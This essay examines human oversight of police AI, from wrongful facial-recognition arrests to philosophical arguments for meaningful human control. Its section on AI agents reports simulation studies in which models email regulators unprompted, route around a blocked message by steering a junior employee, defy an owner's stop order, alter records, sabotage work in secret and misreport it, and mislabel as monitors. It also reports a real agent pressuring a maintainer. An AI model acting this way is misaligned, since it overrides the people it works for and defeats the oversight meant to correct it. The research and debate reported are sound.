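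In Reno, the Peppermill casino's system matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer explained it away. According to Biometric Update, the officer suggested that a state licensing employee might have been involved in a conspiracy to issue it. Dillon, a Florida man, makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Police arrested him for trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. He says they ignored a report that the suspect was a regular customer there.

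At Kenwood, the safety staff reached the right conclusion, but the principal didn't know it. A similar failure occurred in Reno after the arrest. A city lawyer could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and asked a detective to investigate. The detective watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that the department ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

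| Case | Check that could have stopped the error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Safety staff's review of the picture | The principal did not notice that they had cancelled the alert |
| Lipps | Comparing her with the footage, or checking her whereabouts | The detective did neither, she alleges |
| Osorio | The same, and an informed decision on the warrant | The detective did not investigate or disclose the AI match, he alleges |
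| West Midlands | Looking up the fixture | Nobody did |
| Killinger | His driving licence | The officer suspected that it was fraudulent |

A check can also fail because it isn't independent of the machine. Detroit police put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a line-up after a facial recognition search, and a carjacking victim picked her out. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail in February 2023 for a crime she had not committed. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

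The police in this case had a human witness confirm the match, a step that Osorio's lawsuit says was missing, but a lookalike who fools the software can fool a witness too. Detroit's police have since stopped making arrests based on line-ups that come from a facial recognition search. Phone or bank records that place the suspect near the crime would be better corroboration because they don't depend on the suspect's face.

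### How often this happens

Police in the United States are known to have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people because they relied on incorrect face matches, according to Common Dreams. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many searches American police make and how many lead to an arrest. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a far better record over many millions of searches than over a few thousand.

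The known cases are also unusual. Osorio was at work in another state, Lipps had bank records, and Dillon lived hundreds of miles away. An innocent man who lives near the crime and was home alone that night would find it much harder to prove a mistake. He may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and his case would then be counted as a success for the system. On the other hand, journalists choose shocking cases, and lawsuits begin with one side's version.

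The cases also don't show how much harm the software adds. Witnesses identified the wrong people long before police used facial recognition, and a detective who doesn't check a face match might not check an informant's tip either. To estimate the added harm, researchers would need to compare wrongful arrests in similar investigations with and without the software.

British police forces make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition requests a year but generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, according to the police inspectorate's November 2026 report, summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). Inspectors also found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it.

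In an accompanying survey of 779 users of the national police database, about a third of officers did not know that a facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training in facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

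The UK's data protection regulator made a similar distinction between the two technologies when it audited the Met. It made 11 recommendations for live facial recognition and 18 for retrospective searches, including all three that it called urgent, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. A mistaken retrospective search is less likely than a mistaken live match to be noticed before it leads to an arrest, although live cameras attract the protests.

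If one British search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 30 such arrests a year. No one could confirm or rule out that number from current police records.

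## AI agents that act without instruction

In the police cases, software suggested a name, an object or a fact, and people decided what to do about it. An AI agent can make that decision and act on it. It consists of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a company's files. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary words. The model writes out an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next action. This continues until the model marks the task as finished.

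A gun-detection camera can produce only the few outputs its designers specified, but an agent with an unrestricted email account can send any message to anyone. Suppose a police records clerk asks an agent to organize a case file, and the file contains notes suggesting that an officer invented a witness. The agent might file the notes with everything else, tell the clerk, refuse to continue, or email the prosecutor. Whoever installed the agent may never have considered that it could email the prosecutor.

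Most evidence about what agents do in such situations comes from simulations, in which researchers invent the organisation, its staff and the wrongdoing.

### Emails to regulators

Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for its AI model Claude Opus 4 describes a simulation in which the model managed information for a drug company. While answering a user's simple question, the model found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the Food and Drug Administration. It emailed the evidence to federal regulators and a news organisation before the user could intervene.

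The model's standing instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when it conflicted with routine procedures. A new employee given those instructions might well have done the same. But Anthropic saw similar, somewhat less extreme acts when the instructions were subtler. It thought such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

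Anthropic also used software to search 414 simulated conversations for surprising, high-impact acts that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 by Claude Opus 4, and between 36 and 45 by each of three other Claude models. Not all of these acts involved reporting anyone. Testers had designed the conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so Claude Opus 4's rate of 14% does not show how often it would act this way in ordinary use.

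### What changes the rate

Theo Browne, a software developer, built a test called SnitchBench to compare how readily models report wrongdoing. It gives a model incriminating evidence and tools, then records whether the model contacts the authorities or the press. Simon Willison, a programmer who reran the test, explains that a second language model can read the logs and look for attempts to contact someone outside the organisation. Complaining only to the user therefore doesn't count as reporting.

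Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80%. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, when Grok 4 was instead told to act "tamely", it still emailed a government agency in every run where it had an email tool, and contacted an agency in 17 of 20 runs where it had only a command line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reported anyone.

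The tools a test provides affect which models report. *What can be learned from scary demos?*, a critique of these tests, notes that many models contacted outsiders, but only Claude Opus 4 did so without a dedicated email tool. Browne found that Grok 4 also did so without one. Providing an email tool that the task doesn't need may hint that the model should use it, so such tests could exaggerate how often a model would report in an ordinary office.

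Anthropic later tried to remove some of the hints. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a testing tool in which one model plays the users and colleagues of the model under test, and another grades the conversation. The researchers gave the models routine jobs, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and goals like protecting patients' wellbeing. They buried the signs of wrongdoing in the files. Some models still tried to report the wrongdoing. How often they did depended heavily on how much autonomy the researchers had given them and on whether the organisation's leaders were complicit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

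Some models even reported conduct that the researchers had deliberately made harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic concluded that models respond partly to the structure of the story. A secret memo about dumping resembles a scandal even if only clean water is being dumped.

Recent models rarely contacted outsiders in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 13 models 20 times each through a simulation in which an AI company publishes a misleading safety claim. Models sent or posted confidential information outside the company in 9 of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 runs, six other models did so in 1 run each, and the remaining six never did.

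Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, since a model that disclosed nothing in 20 runs could have a true disclosure rate of about 16%. The researchers also adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, which may have made those models look worse. Because the scenario differed from those of 2025, the low count doesn't prove that newer models report less in general.

Disclosure can also be harder to notice than an email to a regulator. In a scenario from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a model has to improve a funding pitch for a company in Myanmar. The company's files show that its main client uses the product to monitor and target the population. In some runs, the model added concerns about this to the email for investors. A busy founder might approve that email without noticing the change.

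### Acting through a person

The count of 9 runs in 260 excludes cases in which a model persuaded a person to make the disclosure. In an earlier version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a team at Anthropic. Atlas found a test result that contradicted a safety claim the company was about to publish. It raised the matter with the team and then with the company's leaders. The leaders reviewed the evidence and rejected its concerns, and Atlas accepted their decision.

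Then the company released its product, a colleague resigned and the folder with the result disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It could read a discussion channel shared with other companies but couldn't post there. It gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, described possible ways to share it outside the company, and helped her word a question to look like routine curiosity, which she posted. Atlas also warned her that she could lose her job and said it wouldn't ask her to take the risk.

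The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) wrote that the findings raise questions about people's ability to control AI. They are a particular problem for the idea of a human in the loop, because an approval step offers much less protection if the agent can pick who approves. Nothing could have gone out without Jenny's approval, but Atlas had chosen her as the person most likely to agree and had selected the evidence she saw.

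However, another language model played Jenny and all her colleagues, so the simulation can't show whether a real employee would have gone along with it.

### Written rules and technical limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither company wants its models to act independently in this way. As Lynch and colleagues explain, OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to pursue its own goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic tells its model to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps alone.

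AI models did not always follow these rules in the simulations. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a man who was closing his company and concealing a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it sent investors his misleading figures, then found stronger evidence of fraud and told the lawyer handling the closure. The owner ordered it to stop, but it later warned the investors too. In 13 of 20 runs, it made the opposite mistake and altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. Under the rules, it should have refused to help, as it did in at least one run.

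Some agents also hide what they have done. In a simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it reported a routine success and disclosed the interference only when the project leader asked specific questions. A human on the loop can't stop an act that the system conceals. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it might behave differently in a real project. Of the other eleven models, ten never interfered secretly and one did so once.

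A company could assign a second model to watch the first, as AI companies already do. But the second model can share the first one's objections. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label conversations in which a Claude model had refused an instruction, often because the work involved surveillance. When the researchers told the models that an accurate label would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the stated consequence cut the rate from 74% to 3%. Stricter instructions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend.

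The simulations involved invented executives, but an agent has also publicly attacked a real person. The agent, known as MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer who maintains the program rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack that put his reputation at risk, to pressure him into changing his mind.

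These simulations didn't test police software, and they don't show how a gun-detection camera will behave, because a camera can't decide to email a newspaper. They are more relevant to the agents that police forces may buy next, which could have access to records, messages and dispatch systems. A force that installs one should probably rely more on permissions than on instructions. In the Atlas simulation, the blocked email stayed blocked, while OpenAI's written rule didn't stop GPT-5.5 from contacting investors. Permissions have gaps too, as Atlas's use of Jenny showed, but a force can at least check what its agent is able to do.

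### Should an agent report a crime?

Agents may see evidence of serious harm that nobody else is in a position to report. If the drug company had been real, patients could have died, and the only people who knew about the data would have been those hiding it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that agents working inside companies will have access to evidence of misconduct, and that developers could train them to investigate it and make reports that match the strength of the evidence. Developers have not yet tried to make models good at this, so the mistakes models make now don't prove that it's impossible. Agents also have no career to lose, while Jenny hesitated because she feared for her job.

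If AI agents report suspected crimes without being told to, false accusations could far outnumber correct ones, as false alerts do when a camera looks for faces that rarely appear. Suppose agents handle a million tasks, 100 of which involve a serious crime. If they report half of the crimes and one in a thousand of the innocent tasks, the authorities would receive 50 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones.

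Anyone able to put a document in a shared folder could also plant evidence, such as a convincing memo, to get a rival reported. This might work well, since researchers fabricated every incriminating file in the simulations and models acted on many of them. An agent usually has only the files, while a human employee can ask colleagues about a suspicious memo or notice that it doesn't sound like its supposed author.

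When an agent makes a false report, it is also unclear who is responsible. The person accused could blame the developer, the employer or whoever wrote the agent's instructions, and each could blame the others. Anthropic adds that users have a right to privacy and that a confused attempt at whistleblowing could leak their information. It considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current systems, which seems right as long as models report companies that release only clean water.

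Reporting concerns to a person first would prevent many of these mistakes, but it fails when that person is the wrongdoer. An employer could instead give its agents a contact outside the chain of command, who would investigate before telling anyone else. This contact, like any reviewer, would have difficulty deciding which alerts to believe.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies already face a similar decision about their own users. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence, and trained staff read what the software flags. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a fuller investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The referral therefore has a human in the loop, unlike the email from Claude Opus 4.

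According to the police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months earlier without telling the police. The company contacted them only after the shooting.

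Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the earlier decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules then required. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson, a critic of the company, cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to call the police, but managers decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

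OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about referring users to the police. It says it avoids excessive referrals partly because police arriving at someone's home can be distressing, as *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* reports. The crisps incident at Kenwood High School shows how badly a police response can go.

In this case, the software correctly flagged a dangerous person, and people decided not to pass the warning on. Most of the reviewers in the police cases made the opposite mistake. This case doesn't show that software should call the police by itself, because outsiders don't know how many similar conversations led to nothing. OpenAI had not given the conversations to the public or the Canadian government when BetaKit published *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. If one flagged user in a thousand goes on to attack someone, automatic referral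 would also send officers to the homes of the 999 who don't.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company may refer the case, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules. The company had started working with experts on these rules "several months" before her letter, probably before the shooting, but she doesn't mention OpenAI re-examining people it had already banned. She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

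OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but gave no breakdown. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to America's clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day. Referrals for violence are rare enough for people to consider each one carefully. To judge whether they do this well, outsiders would need to know how many flagged cases staff rejected and how many referrals police found credible.

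OpenAI is giving its software more freedom over less serious decisions. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. If ChatGPT ends a conversation by mistake, the user loses that conversation, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary visit from armed police. But ending a conversation doesn't warn anybody, and a determined person can start another elsewhere.

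Courts may eventually decide whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. British Columbia, where Tumbler Ridge is located, sued the company in September 2026. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company and that all of the claims are untested. If the province wins, AI companies will have a strong reason to refer more people to the police, including many who pose no danger. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

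## Arguments for human control, and the objections

People, not software, decided against calling the police about the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge killings. Giving humans the final say means accepting that they sometimes get such decisions badly wrong.

Defenders of human control make four main arguments: people can correct a machine's errors, answer for what happens, listen to the person affected and show mercy, and refuse an unlawful order. Only the argument about errors depends entirely on how many mistakes reviewers catch.

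### People correct the machine's mistakes

The most familiar argument goes like this:

1. Police software will sometimes point to the wrong person or object.
2. Someone who checks each result will notice many of these mistakes.
3. A mistake that someone notices before anybody acts on it does little harm.
4. So a person should check each result before the police act on it.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, from the White House's national framework to new state legislation. Spatola thinks the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

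Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, disputes the second premise. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. Working conditions are part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

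Green argues that ineffective review does harm because it makes flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a police chief asks the city council for a face-matching tool with known weaknesses. Without an oversight rule, the council would have to ask whether the tool is good enough. If a rule requires an officer to review every match, the chief can point to that review, and the council approves the purchase. If the officer can't spot the errors, the rule has helped get the tool approved without making anyone safer. After a wrongful arrest, the chief and the supplier can also blame the officer.

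This objection is strongest where the promise of review decides whether an agency gets the system. If the council would have bought the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer is better than none, provided he doesn't reject too many correct matches. Public opinion suggests that the promise matters. The 88% of people who accepted live facial recognition in the Home Office survey were judging a version in which an officer reviews each match, so some of that support may depend on a safeguard that works less well than they think.

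Defenders of review can reply that the second premise is true of some systems but not others. Reviewers in laboratory studies do badly with lookalike faces, but almost anyone with a clear picture can tell a bag of crisps from a gun, as the safety staff did in the Kenwood case. This reply supports the argument for human review of gun-detection cameras with good pictures, but not a general rule that a human check makes any system safe.

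### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Human officers are biased and inconsistent too. Green reviews evidence that officials can introduce bias when they override an algorithm, so a reviewer may make a reasonably good system less fair as well as less accurate.

Whether human review does more good than harm depends on how often the alerts are correct. In the earlier example, where most alerts were false, an officer who rejected 90% of the false ones and 5% of the correct ones spared 90 innocent people a stop and let an average of about half a wanted person go. If a camera instead produced 962 correct alerts and 10 false ones, roughly the numbers implied by the London police's totals, the same officer would spare 9 people a stop and let about 48 wanted people go.

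If *p* is the precision of the alerts, *r* the share of false alerts that the reviewer rejects and *q* the share of correct alerts that he rejects, review is worthwhile when

*w* × (1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × *q*.

Here *w* is the number of missed suspects we would accept to spare one innocent person a stop. For the accurate camera, *w* has to be more than about five. Many people would accept missing five shoplifters, but few would accept missing five murderers. In a school, where a suspect may be about to shoot someone, *w* could well be below one, though sending armed officers to a child who is only holding a snack is also dangerous.

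The calculation applies to a reviewer at a screen. An officer who walks up to the person and checks their identity should mistakenly let far fewer wanted people go, because he has evidence that the camera lacked. With very accurate systems, it may therefore be better to put less effort into rechecking the picture and more into how officers behave when they arrive.

Making officers justify each override in writing could limit biased overrides, but it could also gradually weaken their ability to oversee the machine. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) describes law professor Thomas A. Smith's analysis of machines whose advice is reliably better than the user's own judgement. Deferring to such a machine is often rational, but over a career it may erode the skills that meaningful control requires, especially in institutions that demand reasons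 only from people who reject the machine's advice.

Kant blamed people's failure to think for themselves partly on a lack of courage. Smith thinks that diagnosis doesn't fit here, because every decision to defer was sound when the person made it, so urging people to think for themselves won't solve the problem. Ranalli, in *Policing and Plato's Cave*, advises police agencies to require that users challenge automated conclusions and keep up their professional skills. If Smith is right, a force would also have to give officers regular cases to decide without the machine. It could ask for brief reasons when they accept a match as well as when they reject one, so that agreeing isn't always less work.

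### The responsibility gap

Suppose nobody could improve on the machine's decisions. Many people would still want a human in charge, so that there is someone to hold responsible. Philosophers have developed this into a more precise argument:

1. When the police wrongly use force on someone, a person should be answerable for it.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
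3. A sufficiently self-directed machine can do things that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control, and blaming the machine itself is pointless.
4. So the police should not use such a machine unless a person controls it closely enough to answer for what it does.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn from experience, named the problem the *responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons three years later. He argued that it could be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for an attack that neither chose, and that a machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

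The gap is limited because some kinds of legal liability require only a causal link to the harm. A city could therefore compensate a wrongly arrested woman even if no one closely controlled the software. But criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and the ability to act differently, and there may be no one whom it would be fair to discipline or prosecute.

Most police systems also aren't self-directed enough to create a responsibility gap. If Angela Lipps's account of her arrest is right, people were to blame, and the difficulty was getting any of them to accept it. Vagle calls this an "accountability sink", in which a police department treats the software as if it had made the decision, so nobody takes responsibility. The remedy is for courts and supervisors to reject that excuse, rather than the closer control of the machine that a true responsibility gap would call for.

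A more troubling objection is that a rule requiring a responsible human may simply supply a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* by taking the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened correctly but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency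 pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium melted.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that they took most of the blame while having the least control over the problems around them. By her account, managers had tolerated a recurring blockage and cut corners on valve tests, designers had built a confusing control room, and regulators had overlooked poor maintenance.

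A face-match reviewer could easily end up in the same position. A force might give one officer hundreds of alerts in a shift, show her blurry pictures, praise her for speed and then discipline her when an innocent man goes to jail. The system would look accountable because her name was on the approval, but the people who designed her job would avoid blame.

This is a good reason not to blame the nearest person automatically. It doesn't undermine the claim that somebody should be answerable, because managers and suppliers can be answerable too. But applying that claim requires a way to decide which of them had the right kind of control.

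### Tracking and tracing at a facial recognition stop

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control, since that person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They also argue that the person doesn't have to be close to the act in time or space.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Their adaptation extends the theory from one person's mind to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, and sets two conditions that any such arrangement must meet.

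The *tracking* condition says the arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. We test this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies shows how a system can give right answers and still fail this test. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it had learned to detect snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

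The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold that person responsible. This person does not have to be in control at the final moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer safely when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving.

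Imagine that a live facial recognition camera flags a nurse on her way to work as a woman wanted for robbery, and an officer stops her. To apply the tracking condition, we can change the facts:

- If the nurse is not the robber, the stop should end quickly. The software responds only to resemblance, so this depends on an officer who checks her identity and believes what he finds.
- If a court withdrew the warrant yesterday, there should be no alert today. This depends on whoever updates the watchlist.
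- If the offence were trivial, the police should not use the cameras to look for her. This depends on the policy for adding names.

If officers would have detained her whatever her documents showed, the arrangement fails the tracking condition even though a human made the stop. Shaun Thompson describes something like this in London, where he says officers who stopped him asked for his fingerprints after he had shown them identification. A police force can also improve tracking without adding a reviewer, for instance by removing expired warrants from the list every morning.

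Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows exactly how the software's errors increase in poor light, but assumes that the police take responsibility for stops. The officer knows he will have to answer for the stop, but thinks "99.9% accurate" means the nurse is almost certainly the robber. No one person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

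Under this account, a police force can close the gap by teaching the officer what an alert means, or by making a commander who already understands it responsible for the deployment. Naming the commander on a form isn't enough, because the account requires the commander to understand what an alert means.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an illegal attack has meaningful control of it, which is why we can blame him. Likewise, a police chief could use accurate cameras to find peaceful critics of the government and remain fully in control. People can also disagree about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to relevant people, such as users, designers or legislators, and leave the choice among them to moral and political argument. The nurse might reasonably think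 that her reasons should count.

### A hearing from someone who can show mercy

Suppose the woman the camera flagged really is wanted, for missing a court date. She explains that her daughter was in hospital that day. Many people think she is entitled to tell this to someone who can understand it and act on it.

One argument for human control is that anyone facing the force of the state is owed a hearing, and that a hearing is genuine only if the listener can understand an unexpected explanation and has the power to be lenient. If machines can't do this, a person must conduct the hearing. In *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, Andrews and McCants (2026) defend the related view that legitimate legal action will always require human judgement. Rules and statistical models treat a person as a member of a category, and her situation may be one that nobody considered when writing the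 rule or collecting the data.

Critics can point out that police officers often don't listen and may show mercy unequally. If officers mostly let off drivers who remind them of their own sons, their mercy is a form of bias. A machine that treated everyone alike would at least avoid that bias.

The claim that machines can't follow an explanation is also becoming harder to defend. Vagle cites an experiment in which people rated an AI system's moral reasoning above a human's for virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. He takes this as a warning that officers will defer to such systems. But it could also mean that a language model would give the woman a more thoughtful reply than a tired officer would.

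The best reply is that giving someone a hearing involves more than producing a good answer. An officer who ignores her has wronged her, and she can complain about him, question him in court and expect him to justify himself. A system that fails to take account of what she says has only malfunctioned. This seems right about present machines, but it depends on a view of what people owe one another, which someone who cares only about results will not accept. Unequal mercy is also a real problem, but a force can reduce it by recording when officers are lenient, without taking away their discretion.

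This argument supports oversight by someone who can give people a hearing, such as the officer in the street, a custody sergeant or a judge. Oversight rules usually provide someone else, such as an analyst in an operations centre who looks at a picture for ten seconds and hears from nobody. The argument is weak against an automatic lockdown, because people can listen to explanations before they unlock the doors. It is strongest against a machine that arrests or injures someone before any person has listened to them.

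### Officers who can refuse an order

Police officers are also a check on the people who command them:

1. A ruler who wants to use force unlawfully needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of those people may refuse or tell others, and a ruler who expects this may never give the order.
3. Machines that obey whoever controls them will do neither.
4. So replacing officers with such machines removes a protection against tyranny.

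*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to soldiers and officials as well as police. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, and advanced AI could make much of that cooperation unnecessary.

The number of people who could expose an illegal order matters more than any one officer's courage. If each of 300 officers has a 1% chance of exposing the order, and they decide independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will do so. If one technician can send the same order to 300 robots, the chance is 1%. Real officers share training, loyalties and fears, so they don't decide independently and 95% is too high. But the difference would remain large under much less favourable assumptions.

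Critics can object that police forces have carried out many cruel orders with few refusals. A machine built to reject unlawful orders might be more dependable than a frightened recruit. In the simulations of AI agents, some models, which have no careers to protect, did object to wrongdoing.

Such a safeguard would be worth having, but whoever controls the machines may be able to remove it. A president has to replace or intimidate thousands of people to make human officers obedient, but may need only one software update to do the same with robots. Outside control over updates would help, but whoever exercised that control could also remove the safeguard. The simulations also showed that models don't reliably follow the rules their developers give them.

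This argument applies mainly to machines that use force and to surveillance that lets a few people do what once took hundreds. It applies little to today's school cameras. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken the argument, because accurate cameras would be more useful for finding dissidents than error-prone ones.

### Threats that leave no time

Some decisions happen too fast for human review. A gunshot sensor can lock a school in about three seconds. If it waited for a reviewer who took a minute, an attacker could walk through several doors.

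Aviation has dealt with a similar problem in collision avoidance systems, which direct aircraft away from each other. Policy requires pilots to defer to these systems in a split-second emergency, although they can override them for good reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this case to show how someone can be responsible for an accident because of what they did or failed to do earlier. The pilot has a duty to check before the flight, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. If an engineer or inspector failed to do their part, they may be responsible instead.

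A school could treat a lockdown the same way. The head teacher and the supplier would decide in advance what triggers it, test it, and make sure a mistaken lockdown doesn't trap anybody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the surroundings as well as the machine, such as by giving self-driving vehicles their own lanes because they can't yet deal safely with cyclists. A school could similarly install doors that lock from the outside but always open from the inside.

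Approving a machine's response in advance is harder when the response is to use force. Some writers on autonomous weapons think control is adequate if commanders follow proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Others insist that a person approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept advance approval in principle but doubt that commanders can currently manage it. A commander would have to consider how accurate the weapon was, who might be nearby, whether the staff could switch it off in time, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. A police chief who approved an armed robot would face most of the same questions, and the sides would be less clearly divided than on a battlefield.

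The argument from speed supports automatic responses that are narrow and reversible, such as locking a door. It is much weaker for decisions about whom to arrest, and no one can reverse a lethal mistake.

### If reviewers catch few mistakes

The arguments for human control have different chances of surviving the poor results from the laboratory.

| Reason for human control | If reviewers catch few mistakes | The person it supports |
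|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Fails unless a force shows that its own reviewers do better | A reviewer with tested accuracy |
| Answerability | Survives, but shifts towards whoever chose the system and designed the reviewer's job | A commander or agency head who understands the system |
| A hearing and mercy | Survives, since people who are correctly identified are owed a hearing too | An officer or judge who deals with the person directly |
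| Refusing unlawful orders | Survives, even if the machine never errs | Many officers, with legal protection when they refuse |

Most oversight rules provide for a human reviewer at a screen, and the case for that role depends heavily on the argument that people correct errors. A police force that can't show that its reviewers catch errors could still defend keeping humans in policing, but it would have to give them different work.

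### Proof, a name, an institution or a ban

One response to these objections, which Green proposes, is to keep human review but require agencies to show that it works before they adopt an algorithm. For a face-matching system, a police force would have to test its own reviewers on the lookalikes that the software finds, with false matches as rare and shifts as busy as in practice. It would have to repeat the test after a major software update, because a better system makes different mistakes.

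Another response is to name someone who must answer for the system. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a named, accountable human behind every AI-assisted decision, while Police1 tells commanders to make a named executive accountable for how the agency governs AI. A junior officer who is named risks taking the blame for failures they had little control over. An executive can hire more reviewers or switch the system off, but may be too remote to know that a particular arrest was careless. A force needs both, with each answering for what they could have changed.

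Green would go further and move the main task of oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

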